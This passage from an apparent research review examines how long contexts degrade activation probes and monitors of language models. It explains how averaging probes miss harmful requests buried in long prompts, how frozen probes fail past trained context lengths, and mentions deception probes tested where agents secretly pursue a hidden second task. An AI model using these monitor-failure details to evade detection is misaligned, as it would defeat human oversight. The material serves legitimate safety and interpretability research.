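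More context can also undo a structure. When OLMo 2 read pairs of neighbours from a line of 16 words, the line formed quickly in its hidden states and collapsed much later, even though the prompt kept supplying pairs from it. Neither dilution nor accumulating evidence predicts this, because the new pairs should have maintained or strengthened the line. When the pairs were in the user's message instead, the hidden states matched the line best only after a context about nine times as long, so the timing depends heavily on the prompt's layout.

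### Straighter paths in longer contexts

Hosseini and colleagues measured a different geometric property, how sharply the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. At each token, they took the angle between the step just made and the step that follows, which is 0 degrees if both steps point in the same direction. "Straightening" is the average angle at the first layer minus the average at a later one, so a high value means that the path is much straighter at the later layer. A straight path may help prediction, because the next hidden state lies roughly in the direction of the last step.

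They gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a 6 × 6 grid and inserted short test walks of five words either near the start or near the end of a context of up to 1,024 tokens. Late in the context, the path through the middle layers was straighter by about 0.75 standard deviations. It also had fewer effective dimensions and was more elongated. Both of these measures use the variances λ1, λ2, … of the path along its principal components:

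effective dimension = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

elongation = 1 − λ2/λ1

A path that varies equally along two directions has an effective dimension of 2 and an elongation of 0. If the variances are 9 and 1, the effective dimension falls to about 1.2 and the elongation rises to 0.89. In the experiment, longer context lowered the effective dimension by 1.37 standard deviations and raised the elongation by 0.93 standard deviations. Hosseini and colleagues looked at the path through only seven consecutive tokens, so this result does not contradict the finding by Lubana and colleagues that dimension rises through a text.

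Straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's scores for valid neighbours, but this was calculated from averages at just five context lengths. To check for copying, Hosseini and colleagues also placed the test walk once near the start of the context, which made no difference to straightening. This check is weak because the grid has only 60 edges, so a walk of about 1,000 steps has already crossed each one about 17 times on average, and a copying circuit only needs pairs of adjacent nodes to have appeared before.

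A model can learn from its context without its path becoming straighter. Hosseini and colleagues gave the model question-and-answer examples, such as countries and their capitals, and looked only at cases it got right. The path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but its straightness did not change over the answers. With riddles, the path became less straight over the answers. Straightening therefore seems to track how predictable the next stretch of text is, and a long conversation with a regular format could cause straightening without changing what the model represents about truth or about itself.

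### From word graphs to conversations

Experiments with random walks show that text can rearrange a model's representations of familiar concepts without an instruction or a speaker to imitate. They also show that building an arrangement from scratch usually takes hundreds of tokens. The opposite-day reversal took three turns, so the model probably relied on something it had already learned, such as how people play that kind of game.

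Truth and persona probes also rely on a direction that many different statements share, and word graphs don't seem to have one. When Ransome kept the same words but shuffled their places on the grid, the directions that represented the new layout were barely related to the old ones. These experiments tracked distances between words, so they can't show whether a frozen truth probe would have faced an offset, a rotation or a reassignment.

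Neighbour mixing suggests one way such a probe could go wrong. Suppose a word scores 2 on some probe and the words around it average −2. Adding the neighbours' average, as in the ring example, brings the word's score to 0, although what the model encodes about the word itself may not have changed. A statement's final token gathers information from much further back than one word, so the effect on a truth probe could be larger or smaller. A control could place the same statement after a scrambled version of the conversation, which keeps the vocabulary but removes the claims. If the score moves just as far, the surrounding words are enough to explain the shift.

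Given the results of Lepori and colleagues, it is unclear how far a persona reading from one part of a conversation carries over to another. A model might show a strong villain reading throughout a long role-play and lose most of it when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. A probe applied only during the role-play would miss this drop.

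## Probe accuracy at increasing context lengths

Researchers usually fit probes on short prompts, but a session with a language model can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The extra text could make a frozen probe fail even if the topic stays the same. The hidden states for the same words may differ late in a text, through an offset shift or a rotation. Information from early in the text may have faded by the token where the probe reads it. Or the probe may read each hidden state as well as it did on short prompts, but the rule that combines the scores of many tokens into one verdict may fail. Someone who saw only the verdicts could easily mistake that last failure for drift in the model's concept representations.

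### Combining the scores of many tokens

A monitor for harmful requests has to judge a whole text, while a probe scores each token. The simplest rule flags the text if its highest token score passes a threshold. If each harmless token has a probability *p* of passing by mistake, and the tokens are independent, then

chance of a false alarm in n tokens = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, this rule raises a false alarm on 5% of 500-token texts and 99% of 50,000-token texts. To keep the rate at 5% for a million-token text, *p* would have to be about 1 in 20 million, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the harmful passages. Neighbouring tokens often get similar scores, so a text has fewer independent chances of an error than it has tokens, but the number of chances still grows with length.

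Averaging has the opposite problem, since it can miss harmful text in a long context. If 100 harmful tokens score +4 and 300 harmless ones score −1, the average is +0.25, just above a threshold of zero. With 39,900 harmless tokens instead of 300, the average falls to −0.99, well below the threshold, even though the harmful tokens still score +4.

An attention probe uses a weighted average, with softmax weights that it learns along with the scores. If the harmful tokens have logits 5 higher than the rest, each counts about 148 times as much as a harmless token. Enough harmless tokens will still outweigh them, for the same reason that a long text dilutes a prompt's share of the model's own attention. A rolling mean avoids this by averaging over short windows and taking the highest average. The table gives the score of the same 100 harmful tokens in texts of three lengths.

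| Rule | 400 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 3.90 | 0.36 | −0.93 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Rolling means also dampen isolated errors. One token at +4 among nine at −1 gives a window average of −0.5. But a longer text has more windows, so false alarms can still become more common if high scores cluster.

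### Gemini probes on million-token prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found these failures in a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The single-request attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. For the long test, they put an attack request before several code repositories, after them, or just before the last one, producing prompts near Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They built harmless long prompts similarly, from ordinary coding requests. They chose each threshold using only short prompts.

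| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Rolling means with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |
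| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

As expected from the arithmetic, both kinds of average missed most of the long attacks, while the maximum caught them all but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Both this design and one found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, kept missed attacks and false alarms low on long prompts without being trained on any.

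Training on long prompts also works, but the hidden states for million-token prompts did not fit in the memory of the processors used for training, and moving them in and out made training cost 22 times as much. The resulting probe had an overall test error of 2.38%, compared with 2.53% for the AlphaEvolve design and 2.64% for the rolling-means probe.

These overall figures understate how much better the probe trained on long prompts does on long attacks than the two designs that need less compute. It missed less than half as many long attacks as either of them. The test error averages over short and long test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so even the plain attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks, has a test error of only 3.53%.

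When a request comes first, later text cannot affect its hidden states, so they are the same as in a short prompt. The averaging probe missed more than 99% of long attacks across all placements, so it must have missed many of these too. An offset or rotation at the request's own tokens cannot explain those misses. They happened because the hundreds of thousands of code tokens outweighed the request in the average.

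A request at the end is a harder test, because its hidden states can depend on all the code before it. The rolling-means probe caught about 97% of long attacks overall, which rules out a shift large enough to hide most requests. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed because the published error rates pool the placements, the code was related to the request, and the long prompts used different requests from the short ones. The probe missed fewer attacks in long prompts than in short ones, perhaps because those requests were easier to detect or because a longer text has more windows that could pass the threshold.

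Refitting a probe doesn't identify the cause either. The same attention design missed 87.88% of long attacks before its training included long prompts and 1.34% after. When a frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, this usually suggests rotation, but training can also sharpen the probe's attention weights. In the toy example, raising the harmful tokens' logit advantage from 5 to 12 raises the million-token score from −0.93 to 3.71 without changing the hidden states.

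A monitor that reads the text can also miss more attacks when they are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model prompted to classify the same requests, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones.

### Probes on long agent sessions

In the Gemini test, the long text was mostly code around a single request. Agent sessions, in which a model calls tools and reads the results, are more realistic, but their content changes as they grow. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe's main component is a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory at every token. The training sessions had a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,200, so the study does not test whether a probe trained on short prompts works on long inputs.

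Alfano and colleagues divided test sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and grouped the chunks by how much text came before them. Detection became less accurate as the preceding text grew. Language models that judged the written text without access to Beam's hidden states also became less accurate, so the later chunks may have been harder to judge. Alfano and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the decline to length alone because the content also differed. Only 29 of the 2,145 sessions in this comparison reached 128,000 preceding tokens.

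The probes were also tested for false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. Their thresholds had been set so that each probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate, more challenging set. On the coding sessions, the recurrent probe flagged 0.56%, a probe that scored each token separately flagged 0.65%, and an attention probe flagged 1.62%. Setting a threshold on whole sessions rather than single tokens accounts for the many chances of error in a long text, as long as later sessions are similar in length to those used to set it. The recurrent probe also flagged the fewest sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, though the uncertainty for those sessions is large.

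Another solution is for the probe to read the same number of tokens however long the session is. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to know are false. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", followed by a prewritten answer. The probe reads only this exchange, once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes." The monitor uses the difference between the two scores, which cancels any shift that a long context adds equally to both.

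The best of these probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents secretly pursue a second task during long sessions. The method depends on the model carrying information about its earlier actions forward to the question. If that information faded, the probe could not detect it, and no rule for combining scores could recover it.

The training set of Hollinsworth and colleagues includes 1,764 long prompts, about 1% of the set, ranging from 5,493 to 190,011 tokens. Each contains a passage from a book followed by a factual question with a true or false answer. The probes therefore had some exposure to long contexts, but because these prompts are training data, they do not show how accuracy changes with length.

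In another experiment, which comes closer to a length test, they applied frozen probes to the same agent steps with and without the agent's earlier reasoning in the context. On the smallest of three Nemotron-3 models from Nvidia, keeping the reasoning lowered the AUC by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving it between 0.47 and 0.60, close to chance. Keeping it lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.08 on the middle model and changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest.

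Written reasoning appears in just 5.5% of the training examples, so the probes may have failed because the text was unfamiliar rather than because it was longer. The stable result on the largest model does show that frozen probes can tolerate this extra context.

### Information that a model encodes but does not report

If a probe misses something at the end of a long text, the information may have faded or the probe may be reading the wrong direction. Refitting the probe on long texts helps distinguish these cases. Lu, Gao and colleagues did this in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) with small open models of the time, including Llama 3 8B. In one task, they gave the model 100 random keys, each paired with a random value, and asked for the value of one key. In a second task, they gave it a question and 30 documents, one of which contained the answer.

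Lu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier at every layer to predict the position of the right pair or document from the last token's hidden state. For the pairs, the best layer's classifier was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the key was missing. For the documents, too, the classifier was more accurate than the model's answers at every position. They called this "know but don't tell". The classifiers located items in the middle of the prompt at later layers. In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered less accurately when the right document was in a position that the classifiers could locate only at later layers.

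"Know" overstates this result. Picking one position out of 100 takes less than 7 bits of information, while the model had to copy a 128-bit value, so a hidden state could easily hold the position without the value. Lu and colleagues also point out that locating a document differs from being able to use it in an answer. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong answer about early text does not prove that the model has lost all information about that text.

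How much earlier information a model retains depends on its architecture. State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory that decays a little at each token as new information comes in. If 99.9% of the contents remained after each token, 37% would be left after 1,000 tokens and 0.7% after 5,000. In models such as Mamba2, the rate of decay depends on the input, so the model can learn to retain some information longer. Hybrid models combine this memory with attention layers.

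In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) repeated the location test on all three kinds of model, using 35 pairs or 13 documents. Guessing would give 9.1% accuracy for the pairs and 14.3% for the documents. The table shows average accuracies.

| Location test | Transformers | State-space models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
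| Pairs, middle position, best layer | 88.2% | 40.7% | 98.2% |
| Pairs, all positions, best layer | 94.2% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| Pairs, all positions, last layer | 78.3% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Documents, middle position, best layer | 51.7% | 15.2% | 43.2% |
| Documents, all positions, best layer | 68.2% | 43.1% | 60.1% |
| Documents, all positions, last layer | 40.9% | 28.9% | 40.4% |

The state-space models' probes were more than 90% accurate on both tasks for items at the end of the context, but barely better than guessing for a document in the middle. These probes were fitted on the same task, so a rotation of the representations since some earlier setting cannot explain the loss. Either the information had faded or it was no longer in a form a linear probe could read. The models also differed in training and size, so the memory mechanism may not explain the whole gap.

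Accuracy also depended on the layer, peaking before the last one in every model and on both tasks. On the document task, the transformers' accuracy fell 27 percentage points between their best layer and the last. Someone who probed only the last layer could conclude that the model no longer encoded an early document, even though a probe could still read the location from an earlier layer.

Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, controlled position more tightly by moving the document with the answer through ten positions among nine irrelevant documents. They did this for each of 800 questions, keeping the question, the other documents and the total length the same. The answer accuracy of the transformer Pythia-2.8b was 5.2 percentage points higher when the document came first than when it was in the middle, and 7.5 points higher when it came last. Two state-space models of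 similar size were also more accurate with the document at the end, but not at the beginning.

Linear probes could nevertheless detect, in both kinds of model, whether the document was near an edge or in the middle. Behera and colleagues note that this does not show that the model stored or used the document's content. The advantage at the beginning also depended on the prompt. A different template cut the transformer's advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5, and putting the question both before and after the documents gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage where it previously had none. Comparisons of early and late positions therefore need to use the same prompt format throughout.

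### What a clean position test needs

A clean test would place the same passage at several depths in neutral filler and record the probe's score at the passage's last token. Scoring a single token means that no rule for combining scores can affect the result. Filler after the passage cannot affect this score, so if changing only that filler changes the score, the experiment contains an error. A second score at the end of the text would show how much of the information remains after the filler.

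At each depth, the researchers would apply the frozen probe and refit another on separate passages. If the frozen probe lost accuracy but kept its AUC, this would point to an offset. If its AUC also fell but the refitted probe worked, this would point to a rotation. If both probes failed, the information would have faded or taken a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers would also need to test different kinds of filler, since the scores may depend on its vocabulary or format rather than its length.

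None of the long-input studies meets all these conditions. Behera and colleagues varied only the passage's position, but they surrounded the passage with competing documents and fitted their probe on the same task. Kramár and colleagues compared a frozen attention probe with one trained on long prompts, but they used related code as filler and different requests at different lengths. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the steps and labels the same, but the text they added was the agent's own reasoning. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* used neutral padding, but the padding was only the length of an ordinary prompt.

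A much smaller experiment comes closest to directly comparing frozen and refitted probes by length. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers and trained probes to predict the range in which the model's next number would fall. They trained one probe on series of 10 to 20 values and another on series of 3 to 40, then tested both on series shorter than 10 or longer than 20.

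A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain 90% of the numbers that the model generates. Coverage was slightly further from such targets for the probe trained on a narrower range of lengths, especially at lengths far from that range. The series came from the same kinds of curve at every length, so mainly the length changed. But 40 numbers is a short prompt, and each extra number, unlike neutral filler, gives the model more evidence about the curve.

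The evidence on how context length affects truth probes is only indirect. In Lampinen and colleagues' role-play dialogues, the ranking of unrelated questions stayed stable, which suggests that added conversation does not by itself reverse a truth direction. But those dialogues were far shorter than a million tokens and were not neutral filler. A direct test should begin at depths within the trained context length, because the model was not trained on positions beyond it.

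## Hidden states beyond the trained context length

During training, a language model's later layers adapt to the hidden states that its earlier layers produce. When a text runs past the trained context length, those hidden states can change so much that the later layers stop working. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, ran Llama-3-8B on texts twice as long as its 8,192-token limit, and the model's perplexity rose from 6.74 to more than 1,000. A truth probe may fail on such a text because the model has stopped working properly rather than because its representation of truth has changed.

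### Position encodings

Attention computes each logit as the dot product of the current token's query vector and an earlier token's key vector. This product does not depend on word order, so most models add a position encoding.

The most common position encoding is rotary encoding, or RoPE. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. Each pair rotates at a different speed. In a common setup with 32 pairs, the fastest rotates 57 degrees per token, while the slowest rotates only 63 degrees over 8,192 tokens. If the training texts are no longer than that, the slowest pair's rotations for two tokens 16,384 apart differ by 125 degrees, a difference that never occurred in training.

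Relative biases change the attention logit directly. The T5 encoding adds a learned number that depends on the distance between the tokens and is the same for all distances above a limit. ALiBi subtracts an amount proportional to the distance. Models with no explicit encoding (NoPE) can still infer position, because each token attends only to earlier ones. A newer scheme, HoPE, keeps RoPE's rotation for the fast pairs and leaves the slow pairs unrotated, which avoids angles that did not occur in training.

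### The positional part of a hidden state

Dong and colleagues split the hidden state *h* at position *t* into two parts:

h_t = p_t + c_t

The positional part *p_t* is the average hidden state at position *t* over about 32,000 texts. The content part *c_t* is the remainder for a particular text. Because *p_t* is the same for every text, a change of *d* in it moves every probe score at that position by w·d. This offset shift doesn't change the ranking of items at the same position, but a comparison between an early item and a late one can still be wrong because their offsets differ.

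The researchers trained several versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on texts of 2,048 tokens and ran them on texts of 8,192. Only two versions kept predicting text well, and in both, the positional part of the hidden states past 2,048 tokens stayed similar to the positional part before it. In the others, the positional part changed abruptly just past that length.

Both successful versions used sliding-window attention. One had an 80-token window and no position encoding. Information in that model can travel at most 80 tokens per layer, or 1,760 over its 22 layers, so hidden states at the last few hundred training positions already had the same positional part as those beyond the trained length. The other version combined a 512-token window with RoPE, and the same window failed without RoPE.

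At twice the trained context length, the positional parts of hidden states inside and outside the trained limit had a cosine similarity of 0.30 in Llama-3-8B and 0.24 in Yi-9B. A small model without positional encodings (NoPE) had a higher similarity of 0.71, but its perplexity reached 351, compared with 103 for Yi-9B. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's performance degrades.

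An intervention gives better evidence that the positional part causes the failure. In the NoPE version of TinyLlama, Dong and colleagues replaced the positional part at one early layer with values stretched from the trained range. On 4,096-token passages from books, perplexity fell from more than 1,000 to 15.6, not far above the original model's 11.9 at 2,048 tokens. Most of the rise in perplexity in that model therefore came from a shift shared by all texts.

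In *Mesa-Extrapolation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that individual hidden-state values also leave their usual range. They recorded selected coordinates in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and used the value at the 4,000-token training limit as a threshold. The value crossed the threshold at around 12,000 tokens with Dynamic-NTK, which slows RoPE's rotations as the text grows, but did not cross it with ReRoPE, which treats all distances above a cap as equal to the cap. Later tests matched the predictions that Dynamic-NTK would fail at around that length and ReRoPE would not.

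A value that crosses a threshold when a model fails could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Ma and colleagues also proved that some weights make a transformer fail in this way, but the proof does not show that trained models have such weights.

### Why the variance of attention output shrinks

The output of attention is a weighted average of value vectors, one from each visible token:

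o = a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n

Take one coordinate, and suppose that its values are independent across tokens and have variance σ². If the weights are fixed, then

Var(o) = σ²·(a_1² + … + a_n²)

With equal weights of 1/n, the variance is n·σ²/n² = σ²/n. With unequal weights, the sum of squares cannot exceed the largest weight, because the weights add up to 1. If the logits differ by at most Δ, the largest weight is at most e^Δ/n, so the variance is at most e^Δ·σ²/n. The same limit on the largest weight makes the attention share of early text fall.

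Real attention weights depend on the tokens' content. The output is then the average of e^s·v divided by the average of e^s, where *s* is a token's logit and *v* is its value vector. Both averages converge as the number of tokens *n* grows, so the variance still falls as 1/n if the logits are bounded. Going from 8,192 tokens to 131,072 would cut the standard deviation to a quarter. As the content part shrinks, the output approaches its mean, which belongs to the positional part, rather than zero.

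*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) measured the standard deviation of one coordinate in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. For random tokens without position encoding, it fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the sequence length. It also fell clearly for real sentences, whose words aren't independent. The shrinkage also happens within the trained length, where later layers can adapt to it. Past that length, later layers receive inputs with less variation than any in training.

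Normalisation does not solve this, because it rescales the shared and varying parts of each vector together. Suppose attention output has two coordinates, one that is always 4 and one that is 3 or −3 depending on the text. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives (0.8, ±0.6). With sixteen times as many tokens, the second coordinate shrinks to ±0.75 and the length to 4.07, so the normalised vector is (0.98, ±0.18). The difference between texts is now less than a third of what it was. A probe on the second coordinate would still rank the texts correctly, but a threshold of 0.3 would miss every positive one.

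### Attempts at correction

Li and colleagues tested normalisation applied directly after attention in a one-layer model trained to find the largest item in lists of up to 16 items. Without normalisation, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% at 16 items to 20.8% at 16,384. Normalisation raised accuracy at 16,384 items only to 22.6%. Sharpening the attention as the list grew raised it to 27.1%, and combining the two raised it only to 30.4%.

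*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) found that the training procedure also matters. Its 400-million-parameter models trained on 2,000-token texts, and their performance on longer texts peaked partway through training and then declined. Weight decay, a standard method that keeps a model's weights small, made the decline start sooner. The models seemed to overfit to the length of their training texts.

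Dropout, which randomly sets some numbers in the hidden states to zero during training, reduced the problem. It worked best after normalisation, just before the next matrix multiplication. The researchers briefly trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, further on 4,000-token texts. When trained with dropout, the model found a single planted fact every time in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, whereas without dropout it could not find one in 8,000 tokens.

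Dropout only partly preserves performance beyond the trained length. On RULER, a broader set of long-context tasks, the model with dropout scored 74.1% at the trained length, 50.6% at 8,000 tokens and 25.5% at 32,000. The model without dropout scored 83.5% at the trained length. Vasylenko and colleagues also designed a form of dropout that preserves variance, which did somewhat better on RULER, but it corrects a mismatch that dropout itself introduces, not the 1/n effect. Adding attention sharpening to dropout improved results further, so the two methods probably address different problems.

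### A comparison from 8K to 512K

In the most detailed comparison, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (November 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 345 million parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens (8K) and tested them on up to 512K. They first varied the position encoding while keeping one type of attention, then varied the type of attention while keeping HoPE as the position encoding.

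With full attention, each token can attend to all earlier ones. The other three types select blocks of text. HiLS selects 32 blocks of about 64 tokens and adds the latest 512 tokens. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) also selects a fixed number of blocks, while DashAttention can select more as the context grows.

The table shows average percent accuracy across three RULER tasks: finding one planted value, finding the value for one key among several, and following a chain of variable assignments.

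| Attention and encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 88 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 81 |
| HiLS, T5 | 92 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 63 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 89 | 67 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, HoPE | 84 | 69 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| NSA, HoPE | 60 | 29 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 57 | 34 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged scores differ widely between tasks. At 512K, HiLS with T5 still found 96% of single planted values but got only 27% of the variable chains right.

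RoPE failed completely at 16K, the first length tested past the limit, even with full attention. Hu and colleagues then applied YaRN, which slows the slowly rotating pairs further so that their angles stay within the trained range, and also sharpens attention. Without retraining, the full-attention model's scores on the three tasks at 16K rose from zero to 99, 93 and 21. The model could therefore still do the task with its existing weights, and unfamiliar angles were probably a large part of the problem. A probe that fails under RoPE at 16K might also recover with YaRN, without being refitted.

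YaRN doesn't always work this well. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, tested it at twice the trained length on a half-billion-parameter model, which scored between 0.5% and 17.8% on three retrieval tasks. Perplexity stayed normal, but the model did only about as well as if the text had been cut to the trained length, so fluent output does not prove that a model is still using the early part of a long text. They attribute the failure to the slowed pairs, which attention heads use to match content over long distances. Hu and colleagues had included retrieval tasks in 5% of their training data, which may explain some of the difference in results.

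### Position probes frozen at 8K

Hu and colleagues also trained a small two-layer nonlinear probe for each layer of the model to predict a token's position from its hidden state. Within 8K tokens, the probes for HiLS with NoPE reduced the average error by 47% compared with always guessing the same position. The reduction was 37% with T5 and 15% with HoPE, the encoding that worked best on long texts.

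Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, position became easier to read in the NoPE model, while its average retrieval accuracy at 128K tokens fell from 42% to 1%. Hu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to positions in the training texts, which is consistent with the decline that Vasylenko and colleagues observed.

The probes were then frozen and applied to texts of 32K tokens. With NoPE and T5, probes on the middle layers stayed fairly accurate up to about 16K, and their errors grew towards 32K. In the NoPE model, retrieval declined over the same range. But the T5 model still found 99% of single planted values at 32K, so a failing position probe does not mean that retrieval has failed. The experiment did not include RoPE, the encoding with which the model itself failed most suddenly.

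The frozen position probes may also have failed because the correct output at 32K is four times larger than any value they were fitted on. Truth probes don't have this problem, since their labels are the same at every length. Refitting the position probes on 32K texts would have shown whether the hidden states still encoded position.

### Attention entropy and the choice of evidence

Entropy measures how widely attention spreads:

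H = −(a_1·ln a_1 + … + a_n·ln a_n)

In the full-attention model with HoPE, average attention entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K. Attention spread evenly over *k* tokens has an entropy of ln *k*, so these values are equivalent to even spreads over about 85 and 1,180 tokens. This effective number of tokens grew about fourteenfold while the context grew eightfold.

To test whether the spreading causes the failure, Hu and colleagues multiplied the queries by a factor that grows slowly with position, reaching about 1.14 at 32K. This roughly halved the change in entropy. At 32K, accuracy rose from 75% to 100% on the first task, from 4% to 97% on the second, and from 5% to 18% on the third. At 128K, the model found 98% of single planted values, up from 0%. Since the weights stayed the same, the spreading must account for much of the failure on the first two tasks.

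Steady entropy is not enough to preserve accuracy, though, because attention can stay concentrated on the wrong text. Between 8K and 64K, entropy changed by an average of only 0.31 in NSA and 0.20 in HiLS with HoPE, yet NSA lost most of its accuracy. The difference in accuracy came from which blocks the models selected. At 64K, HiLS ranked a block with the planted value first in at least one layer in 98% of cases, compared with 10% for NSA.

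Rotary encoding can cause such errors even if the stored vectors don't change. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) held a query and two keys fixed and varied only the distance. The key with the lower score at one distance can have the higher score at another, because the fast pairs add fluctuations that behave like noise. Reducing the influence of the fast pairs makes the ranking of the keys steadier, but it also makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Under certain conditions, Wu and colleagues derive a length beyond which a given comparison must have at least one of these problems.

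A probe could therefore read an intact hidden state at a statement while a token at the end of the text draws on a different statement. The analysis applies to any long context, including contexts within the trained length.

How much such errors matter may depend on how a model retrieves information. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) found that, among 22 open models, those with RoPE in every layer relied mainly on an item's place in a list, while those that vary the encoding between layers relied more on the item's content. In small models trained on 16K texts, with a 128-token window in every other layer, removing RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text lowered a linear probe's accuracy for list position from 91.6% to 82.7%. Accuracy for the object paired with each item stayed at about 99%. Information about position and content can therefore change separately,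 though these probes covered only texts within the trained length.

### Truth and persona directions

None of these studies applied a truth or persona probe past the trained length. Their results suggest that a probe's fixed threshold would fail before its ranking of examples does, because the positional part of the hidden state adds an offset to the scores and the shrinking content part compresses them. But this is an extrapolation from measurements of position, retrieval and variance, and a concept direction could also rotate, which could change the ranking.

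Testing it would require a model that still works at the longer length, such as HiLS with HoPE or SmolLM3 after training with dropout. In a RoPE model at twice its trained length, a truth probe could fail just because the whole model has failed.

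## False statements in the prompt against stored facts

A single false sentence in a prompt can disturb a truth reading. When the sentence conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model often repeats it in its answer. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model's internal representation of the fact changed too. The model may represent the sentence as true, or it may represent it as false and repeat it because that seems to be the expected answer.

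### How often models follow the prompt

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, paired false answers with 450 short factual questions, many about films and books. For example, Gus Trikonis directed the little-known film *Supercock*, but the prompt states that David Nutter did and then asks who directed it. In some runs, the false sentence came before the question. In others, the model's own answer was already in the conversation, and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model to use its own knowledge and not the document.

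The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 41% |

The last column counts all 100 answers. The published rates of 6% to 71% are higher because they leave out answers that matched neither source.

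Models adopted false statements less often when the subject was well known. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least-known third of subjects and 71.0% of the best-known third. The models often had no correct stored fact to override, since they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. But even for the best-known third, four of the five models followed a lone false sentence at least 94% of the time, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

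The layout of the conversation mattered too. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.2% of the time when the prompt quoted its earlier answer in the same message, and 84.0% of the time when that answer was a separate turn. However, only the version with separate turns included a statement that a source disagreed, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

The instruction to use stored knowledge had the largest effect. It nearly eliminated false answers in three models, and with it GPT-5.5 gave its stored answer to most questions. In those cases, the false sentence had changed the answer without erasing the stored fact.

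### Neurons that restrain copying

Induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, are one likely reason models repeat a false sentence in the prompt, such as the claim that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether a few neurons in the last layer suppress this copying.

A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward step, which updates each token separately. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. The model then normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. Entropy neurons add vectors in directions that this matrix maps close to zero, so they barely change the scores directly. But they make the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

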